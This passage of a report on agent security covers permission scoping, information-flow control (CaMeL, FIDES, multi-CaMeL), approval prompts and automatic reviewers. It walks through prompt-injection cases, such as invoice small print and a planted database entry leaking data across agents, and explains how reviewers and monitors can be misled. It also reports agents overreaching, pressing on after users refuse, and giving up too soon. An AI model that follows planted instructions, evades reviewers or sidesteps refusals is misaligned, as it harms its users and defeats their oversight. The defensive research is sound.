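The labels halved the rate of premature escalation but barely changed how often the model avoided powerful tools altogether. With labels alone, the model typically tried each ordinary tool once and then escalated, although a second attempt would have worked, so most of the apparent improvement only delayed escalation. The instruction made the model more likely to retry, and the labels presumably identified the tools the instruction referred to.

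In some models, restraint also meant completing fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated early, but without extra help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. That may be the right behaviour for a payroll system, but it would be annoying for a routine calendar entry.

Labels are easy to add and somewhat robust. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the label values with random numbers left most of the effect in place. But a model can ignore a label, and an attacker who can edit tool descriptions can falsify one. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside enforcement outside the model.

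### Three ways to compute a task's permissions

MiniScope, Progent and elastic least privilege all place ordinary software between the agent and the services. They differ in their inputs and in how they decide.

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, starts from three inputs: a table of which scopes allow which operations, the agent's planned calls, and the scopes the user has already granted. It gives each scope v a cost equal to the number of operations that v allows. It then sets xᵥ to 1 for each scope it selects and to 0 for the rest, and solves:

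minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, such that at least one selected scope covers every planned call

Scopes that the user granted earlier stay selected. If the solution includes a new scope, MiniScope asks the user whether to allow it once, for the session, always, or not at all. It then gives the agent a session token. MiniScope checks each call and attaches the user's real credentials only if the granted scopes allow the call.

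Suppose the owner asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request a scope for deleting mail, which the owner can refuse. If the email instead told the agent to send its reply to a different address, MiniScope would allow the call, because the scope for sending mail covers any recipient. When several grants are minimal, MiniScope also chooses one using a formula that weighs reach against damage, without telling the owner that there was a choice.

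Progent sets finer limits, on the arguments of each tool call. It takes the user's request, the available tools and the results of each call as inputs. A language model writes an initial policy, which is a list of rules such as "allow sending a Slack message if the recipient is Alice". Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. It blocks any call that matches a "forbid" rule or matches no "allow" rule, and returns an error message so the agent can try something else.

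The policy may have to change as the agent learns more. A to-do list in an email, for example, may reveal that the task also involves Slack. The language model then proposes a new policy P′ to replace the current policy P, and a logic solver checks whether P′ would allow any call that P doesn't:

- If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy is equal or narrower, and Progent applies it automatically.
- Otherwise the new policy is broader in some respect, and Progent requires approval.

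Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, ASB. Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with every policy expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and left out attacks that merely steer an agent from one legitimate option to another, such as a different hotel. Progent can't stop those attacks, because the task allows the calls they produce.

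*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent on the grounds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and automatic updates depend on the model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver answers part of this objection by reliably detecting when a policy has become broader, but someone still has to judge whether the broader policy is legitimate.

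Elastic least privilege, the proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, also limits how long an agent holds access. The owner sets a *baseline* that the agent always has and an *envelope* that it can never exceed. The organisation sets a *ceiling* of forbidden combinations, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. When the agent requests more access, the system refuses anything outside the envelope or above the ceiling. For the rest, it calculates a price per minute:

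price = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over everything the agent holds above its baseline. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1.5 if the session has one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 if it has two. If the agent's budget can cover the new total for a set period, the system issues a credential that expires automatically. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner.

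Suppose an agent's baseline already includes reading public comments, which are untrusted input. The agent is charged 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code in a public repository. Adding permission to write there brings in a second property, so the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent can see these rates and has a reason to read first, request write access late and give it up early.

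The properties stay with the session after the access expires, so an agent can't read private code, return the permission and then publish what it read. The design assumes that the platform discards the agent's memory between sessions, so saved notes are a weakness for it, as they are for the Rule of Two. The only evidence for the proposal so far is an illustrative simulation, and nobody has shown that agents would respond to the prices.

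Any of these systems can get in the way of ordinary work, and the evidence on that is uneven:

| System | Legitimate actions refused | Delay | User effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | No measurement | 1–6% longer | Confirmation rate of 18–60% with simulated Gmail users |
| Progent | Task success close to that of an unprotected agent | No measurement, but extra model calls | 6% of policy updates needed approval on AgentDojo |
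| Elastic least privilege | No measurement; moving private code to a public repository would need an exception | No measurement | One combined request instead of 22 in the simulated attack |

The figures for user effort aren't comparable because each measures something different. MiniScope's come from simulated users with fixed habits, such as always choosing "allow once". Progent's 6% is a share of policy updates, so it may still mean a lot of effort on a long task with many updates. Progent's result on task success is the most useful number in the table, since people tend to switch off a control that keeps making their tasks fail.

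### One agent, many tasks

Access limits are harder to maintain when one agent does many jobs. A fixed token that serves every task has to include all the permissions that any of them needs. Each new kind of task can add to this set but never shrink it. The bakery's agent therefore still has the permissions for payroll and publishing while it checks an invoice. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes this as typical in companies, where administrators setting up an agent give it every tool its role might need.

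Teams also expand an agent's combined permissions out of habit. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad read-only role for a first project, then add write access when they want it to fix the problems it finds, and never revisit the role. A similarly over-broad token allowed the agent at PocketOS to delete data.

Separate applications kept their permissions apart by default. On a platform that combines them, the obvious substitute is to issue a new token for each task. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and granting extra access only for the duration of a task. GitHub already supports something close to this, with tokens that are limited to named repositories and expire after an hour.

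Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services and found that an agent that took the narrowest access option at each step rarely ended up with more access than the whole task needed. It finished with a minimal set of permissions in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. However, each workflow stayed within a single Google service, and an integrated agent's tasks often cross several.

The estimate seems harder to make when a task spans several applications, at least for a language model. Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the permissions for given plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices allowed 1.13 times as many operations as necessary for tasks with several steps in one application, and 1.47 times as many for tasks across several applications. GPT-5's ratio was lower but also rose, from 1.03 to 1.12. MiniScope's solver avoids this problem because it treats each application separately.

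Task tokens also have to expire when the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the authority that agents retain after using it, distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over the agent's whole lifetime. A system can authorise every call correctly and still violate least privilege if a token remains valid after it is needed. When an agent monitors a mailbox for months, it isn't clear when the task ends, and a token that lasts as long as the assignment is in effect a standing permission.

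A single platform could make it easier to limit an agent's access, because one component could issue and withdraw the tokens for every connected application. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach those applications. An agent operating a browser in which the user has already signed in, for example, doesn't need a token from the platform.

Task tokens are still useful because they keep the agent from reaching the payroll and the website while it checks invoices. But they can't remove access that the task requires. Even if the token grants only that access, the invoice check combines outside text, private data and a way to send messages, and restricting what passes between them requires a different kind of control.

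## Keeping tasks apart inside one platform

Separate applications keep memory and inputs apart, as well as permissions. A payroll program has no record of what the mail program did, and a sentence in an email can't make it do anything. A merged platform has to rebuild these barriers too. Running tasks in separate environments is relatively easy. Separating what the agent remembers is harder, and controlling how outside text influences its actions is still largely a research problem.

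### Separate environments and accounts

An *execution environment* is the computer, real or simulated, on which a task runs, together with its files, network connections and signed-in accounts. Suppose the bakery's agent checks invoices on a virtual machine where nobody has signed in to the payroll service. Small print on an invoice may still mislead the model, but the browser on that machine has no payroll session for the agent to use. Task tokens don't protect against misuse of a signed-in browser. Separate accounts also help. If the bakery has a mailbox only for supplier invoices, an agent with access to that mailbox alone can't leak the owner's private mail.

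OpenAI's settings for company accounts are a real example. As well as the three settings described earlier, OpenAI has a separate one for Codex Cloud, which runs coding tasks on OpenAI's computers. Changing the Work settings doesn't affect Codex Local, and browser use and network access have their own controls. But each boundary has gaps:

| Setting | What an administrator can separate | What still crosses the boundary |
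|---|---|---|
| Work Cloud | Tasks on OpenAI's computers from files on the employee's computer | Conversations sync across web, phone and desktop |
| Work Local | Tasks on the employee's computer from cloud tasks | OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud |
| Codex Local and Codex Cloud | Coding from office work | Work and Codex can both open local folders, so files can pass between them |

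The gap in Work Local is easy to miss because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the release notes for business accounts, says that local conversations stay on the user's computer. That probably means only that they don't sync to other devices. The help page warns about cloud storage, so it is the better guide for an administrator who blocks cloud tasks to keep data on site.

Projects, which hold related chats, files and instructions, also join Chat to Work. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, a Work task can start with a project's context, so material collected for a chatbot can reach an agent that sends email. Codex is still outside this arrangement, but a user asked for one workspace across all three in *Unified Project Workspaces across Chat, Work, and Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user received a promise that the request would be passed on,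 but no date. Users tend to see a partition as a missing feature, which puts steady pressure on the provider to remove it.

These settings mostly restore the old separation between coding and office work, but they don't keep office tasks, such as checking an invoice and editing the payroll, apart from each other.

### What the agent remembers

An agent can also carry material from one task to another in its memory, even if each task runs on a fresh machine. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on information stored during earlier interactions. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks is "always-on" in this sense, even if it doesn't run continuously.

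Stored information can affect what an agent does and what it can access. A remembered preference can fill in the details of a tool call without anyone noticing. A saved credential can keep working long after the user meant it to expire. After a procedure works once, the agent may repeat it in a situation it doesn't fit. It may also rely on a months-old summary instead of fresh evidence because the summary is easier to retrieve.

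Suppose the bakery's owner goes on holiday in March and tells the agent to pay the flour supplier's invoices without asking her. The agent saves this, and in June it is still paying. Ding and colleagues would ask six things about the saved record:

- **Authority:** what allows it to influence an action?
- **Scope:** which users, tasks and tools may use it?
- **Mutability:** can anyone revise it, or does it expire?
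- **Provenance:** where did it come from, and when?
- **Recoverability:** can anyone undo what followed from it?
- **Actionability:** is it evidence, a preference or a standing order?

An agent whose memory stores only the wording of the owner's instruction can answer almost none of these questions. It would recall the instruction perfectly and still be wrong to act on it. The survey found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, repairing or discarding it. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as an incomplete overview of the field, but the imbalance fits what current products offer.

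ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected applications such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Its sources can therefore include text written by strangers. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and disconnecting an application doesn't delete earlier conversations that used its content. ChatGPT may list the sources behind a personalised answer, but the list can be incomplete.

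OpenAI offers a strict partition called "project-only memory". Chats can refer to other conversations in the same project, but nothing passes between the project and conversations outside it. Shared projects always use this setting, and their members can draw on each other's chats and files in the project but not on each other's personal memories. However, OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* states that Work, the agent, isn't available in a project with project-only memory. The agent therefore has to run without the strictest separation, even though it can do far more harm than the chatbot with a bad memory.

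Under the default setting, the boundary depends on the plan. On Enterprise and Edu plans, chats in a project can't refer to conversations outside it, but they can still use saved memories. On other plans, including Business, chats in a project can refer to conversations outside it, and outside chats can refer to conversations in the project, unless the other project is project-only. A small firm like the bakery would get this weaker boundary.

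### How CaMeL separates control from data

Environments and memory partitions keep material out of a task, so they don't help when the task needs all of it, as the invoice check does. *Information-flow control* instead restricts how the material is used. It labels data and checks the labels before each action. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records how far to trust it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) states that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone."

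CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, is the best-known design of this kind for agents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it extends his own earlier proposal for dividing an assistant between two models. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and plans the work. A *quarantined* model reads outside material but has no tools. For the bakery, the privileged model might write this short program:

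```
invoice = latest_email(sender="flour supplier")
order = read_spreadsheet("flour orders")
check = quarantined_model("Do these match?", invoice, order)
if not check.match:
    send_email(to=check.reply_address, body=check.explanation)
```

The privileged model writes the whole program before the system opens the invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model to read the invoice. If the small print contains an instruction to forward a year of invoices, it has no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything and the quarantined model can't add one. The owner's request has fixed the *control flow*, meaning which actions can occur and in what order.

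An attacker can still tamper with the *data flow*, the values that pass through those actions. The small print might give a false reply address. The quarantined model could return that address as the real one, and the program would run as planned and send the bakery's message to the attacker. Willison's original proposal had this flaw.

CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The reply address came from the invoice, so it is untrusted. If a policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the call or asks the owner. She could avoid the question by taking the address from her contacts, which the invoice can't change.

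### What CaMeL costs

Reported results for CaMeL on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, differ widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give an early figure of 67% of tasks completed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks while performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent.

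CaMeL did worse in a June 2026 rerun. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and the paper's own rival design, also called SecureClaw, each completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's software to their test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Still, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

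One of the two main causes of the losses is that CaMeL has to plan without seeing the data. The privileged model needs each tool's output format in advance, and it can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" when the list determines the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this restriction alone, with no data policies, on professional tasks that several agents complete together. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to plan better without seeing the data, so this loss may continue to shrink.

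The policies cause the rest, and a better model won't necessarily help. Paying an invoice requires the account number printed on it, so a strict rule against using untrusted data to choose a payee blocks legitimate invoices along with fraudulent ones. Someone has to write an exception or approve each payment.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. Tallam and Miller point out that a company with hundreds of tools needs a policy for each one.

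### Improvements on CaMeL

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), relaxes blind planning by letting the planner see some tool results as it works step by step, like an ordinary agent. It hides a result only when showing it would make the planner's context more restricted. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. With its policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

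Other designs aim to make the tracking itself reliable. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret. Suppose a program sets the variable *rich* to true and changes it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL never marks *rich* as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. Their own agent, Randori, runs in a language that protects against such leaks, and they proved this protection with a proof checker. With its checks on, Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

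*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a similar gain, with its system completing roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL when policies are enforced. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues have the agent write its actions in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. The checks happen earlier than in the other systems, because the compiler must accept the code before any of it runs, and it rejects code that could leak classified data. This works even if the model is malicious, provided the compiler and the surrounding library are sound.

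Labels can also protect memory, including the saved notes that are a weak point of Meta's Rule of Two. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and receives a request on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The invoice may contain a planted instruction or a fraudulent account number. SPA stores the invoice with its security label and gives the planner only a description of it on Tuesday. When the plan runs, SPA retrieves the contents with the original label still attached, so the untrusted account number remains untrusted.

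On a version of AgentDojo with several linked requests, SPA let 0.2% of attacks through. Its flow checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because they rejected plans in which outside data drove a consequential action. Better memory doesn't solve this problem, which also arises in the earlier example of the legitimate invoice.

Agents that operate a screen are even harder to protect. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld,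 a test of ordinary computer tasks. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer it into a branch that the plan already contained. This is a reason for an integrated agent to use a connector instead of the browser wherever one exists.

### One broad agent or three narrow ones

A deployer could instead give each agent a small job and have the agents hand work to one another. For the invoice task, a *reader* could see only the supplier's mail, a *checker* could see only the flour orders, and a *writer* could only send email. No agent would then have every permission, so each could use fewer routes alone.

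| | One broad agent | Three narrow agents |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains an order to leak old ones | The agent can fetch and send them itself | The reader can fetch them but needs the other two to pass them on |
| Handoffs | None | Two |
| Sets of permissions to maintain | One | Three |
| An agent misreads the invoice | It has both documents and can check again | The checker has only the reader's account of the invoice |

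The protection depends on what the reader can pass on. If it can pass free text, that text can include the planted order and a year of invoices. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but a planted entry in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

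The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted text, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's instruction and emailed the data out. The leak happened even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that outside text can change the plan for at least one request in any such hierarchy with a source of untrusted data.

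Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every handoff into two channels. One carries the instruction, and the other carries anything that came from a tool, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on a tool's output. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded across five models, though the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Using CaMeL on each agent separately reduced the average to 0.2%, and with multi-CaMeL no attack succeeded. The bakery could get part of this protection more simply by having the reader fill in a form with fields for the date, quantity and price. The reader couldn't pass on a year of invoices through the price field, but it could still enter a false price.

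Dividing work among several agents does not necessarily make them less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the same tools to either a single agent or a coordinator with two to four specialists, and tested both setups on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, without attacks. They performed about equally well, with the single agent completing 71.0% of tasks on average and the group 71.7%. However, these tasks are short and have clear goals, so the results probably understate the trouble that handoffs cause in an office.

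Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat failures between agents as a separate category in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They warn that people may become unable to follow the messages agents send each other, and they list agent identity standards among the remaining gaps.

Delegation can fail in mundane ways, without any agent breaking a rule. At the bakery, the reader might report the invoice total without tax while the checker compares it with an order total that includes tax. The writer would then complain to the supplier about a discrepancy that doesn't exist, and someone would have to piece together three logs to find out why. Handoffs can leave a duty unassigned. If the reader finds no invoice, it may be unclear whether the writer should ask the supplier for one or wait. The owner also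 has three identities to review and revoke, and one overlooked permission can undo the separation.

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems by who governs them. An organisation that governs every agent can change any of them and impose rules on every handoff. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can do this alone, and open environments may have no common rules at all. Multi-CaMeL needs similar control because its labels survive a handoff only if its interpreter handles both ends. A single platform can provide that more easily than five vendors could, so merging is an advantage for this form of separation. The advantage doesn't extend to agents outside the platform. If the flour supplier's own agent answers the bakery's email, the reply arrives without labels, and the bakery's reader has to treat it as untrusted text.

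## Approval of actions by people and by automatic reviewers

Several of the systems described above leave some decisions to a person. MiniScope prompts the user before it adds a scope, Progent needs approval to broaden a policy, and CaMeL can prompt the owner before it sends mail to an untrusted address. All of them rely on the person thinking about the question, but evidence from 2026 suggests that people often don't. Providers have begun to hand many of these decisions to an *automatic reviewer*, a model or rule system that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's action in place of a person.

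### What happens at an approval prompt

Suppose the bakery's agent has found a mistake in the flour invoice and is about to email the supplier. The platform pauses the action and checks the owner's settings. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the owner can have ChatGPT ask for approval before every action, only before making changes, or only before higher-risk actions. Sending a message, deleting a file, changing who has access to a file and spending money can all count as higher-risk. She can turn the prompts off for some apps.

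If an action needs approval, ChatGPT shows a card that names the app and describes the action. The user can refuse, allow this one action, or allow it together with future low-risk actions on the same account. Sometimes she can also choose "Always allow", which lets the agent take the app's supported actions without asking again. OpenAI doesn't offer that choice to members of managed company accounts or for actions that need extra safety review. If she later goes back to being asked, the account stays connected, because the setting only controls when ChatGPT asks.

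In Claude's browser extension, "always allow" applies to a whole website. An owner who selects it so the agent can read one page may therefore also let the agent fill in forms elsewhere on the site. The extension still asks for approval before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

Refusing a call blocks only that call, and the agent usually tries another way to complete the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who refused several requests from Codex. Codex eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. The paper suggests that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. "Don't read my passwords file" is a narrower order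 than "don't do anything that requires my password", but today's approval prompts rarely let users specify which they mean.

### More decisions, and more kinds of them

When applications are separate, people approve payments in a payment tool and commands in a coding tool, and each reviewer usually knows that work. With an integrated agent, whoever started the task has to review all of these actions. In one morning, the bakery's owner may have to judge the wording of an email, a sharing link that might expose the payroll, and a command that tidies a folder. She is the right person to judge the email and could work out what the link exposes, but she probably can't tell whether the command will delete anything.

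The number of approval requests also grows. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, taking two hours in total at ten seconds per approval.

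Each prompt also covers only one action, so an owner who approves every step on its merits can still approve a leak.

### How software practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The questions about permissions went to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

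Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent.

People ration their attention sensibly. Of those surveyed, 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. But 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. Refusing email access conflicts with how people use integrated agents, since connecting a mailbox is often the first thing a user does. The respondents may have been thinking mainly of coding agents, which seldom need email access.

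When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of the agent's activity, 56.1% wanted finer controls over permissions or resources, and 47.7% wanted more transparency about what the agent does. Yet 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are tired, rushed or overloaded. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend making important actions easier to find and having prompts show whether an action can be undone. They also warn against tools that learn from past approvals, because a habit of clicking "allow" may reflect fatigue.

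All of this was self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. People probably overstate how carefully they read. Software practitioners are also better able than most office workers to understand an agent's requests.

### Rules that users write in advance

People who keep getting the same approval question could answer it once, with a standing policy. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

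One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which needed the participant's approval. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
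|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions.

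The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to make those decisions later in the day. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Just 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, even though it would have blocked only overreach there.

It is unclear why this group approved so much more. Selection explains part of the difference, because the people who chose "never" were not prompted for those actions. But selection can't explain why more overreach went through in total. Perhaps having written rules made people assume that any action they were asked to approve was already within bounds, though Yan's data can't confirm or rule this out.

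In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. A reviewer that escalates every suspicious action prevents overreach only when the person who receives the escalation rejects the action.

The simulation lasted about 11 minutes and had no real consequences, and the four categories may have been too broad for anyone to commit to. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, although the original random sample alone gave a similar result. A working version would also depend on software matching each tool to the right category. In a separate test of a model that did this, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

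### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the proposed plans they review, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the approach to a whole task. Many users also avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

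To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what appeared to be a coding study. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed only six that the testers had caught, so using both would have stopped 943.

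The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own files. Yan's participants, who were asked to approve every action, blocked 59.6% of overreach. They also had nothing at stake, but they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts involved overreach. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but together they suggest that people judge better when they see few prompts, can read them easily and often have reason to block them.

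### How an automatic reviewer works

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a review goes through these steps:

1. The platform lets tools that only read, and edits within the project folder, through without review. Programmers can inspect and undo such edits with ordinary version control.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule of the user's already allows them. The reviewer is a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
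3. A quick first pass decides only whether to block, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, the model considers it again with written reasoning and makes the final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from the reviewer, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and text planted in a web page or an invoice doesn't reach the reviewer. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

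This works better against some attacks than others. If the small print on the flour invoice tricks the bakery's agent into forwarding a year of invoices, the reviewer can tell, without reading the invoice, that the owner never asked for that. If the small print only supplies a false reply address, the reviewer sees a tool call to send a plausible complaint and can't tell whether the address came from the owner's contacts or from the attacker.

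OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job in Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app. It examines only the requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox or opening a new website. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is a Codex agent and receives the tool results that Anthropic leaves out. These results let it trace where an address came from, but hostile text in them can reach it too.

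| | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
| Harmful actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 9.7% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour; 0.7% of artificial prompt injections |
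| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

These figures come from the companies' own tests in spring 2026, and the two columns aren't comparable. OpenAI's 0.9% may include requests that users should not have approved. Its 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack and rises to 9.8% when the test includes deletions and data tampering. However, OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. Anthropic's 17% is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

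### What the reviewers miss

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the automatic reviewer failed to block a dangerous action, it had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

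Auto-review doesn't examine actions within the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could do damage there. Such a model could also submit a request that looks harmless. In the team's tests, attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

Newer results for auto mode are better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the manual group may have been doing riskier work. The August announcement doesn't include a newer figure for the share of harmless actions that auto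 mode blocks.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This result is weak evidence of how well auto mode's reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Auto-review's effect is clearer, because the success rate was 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

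### When one company supplies both agent and reviewer

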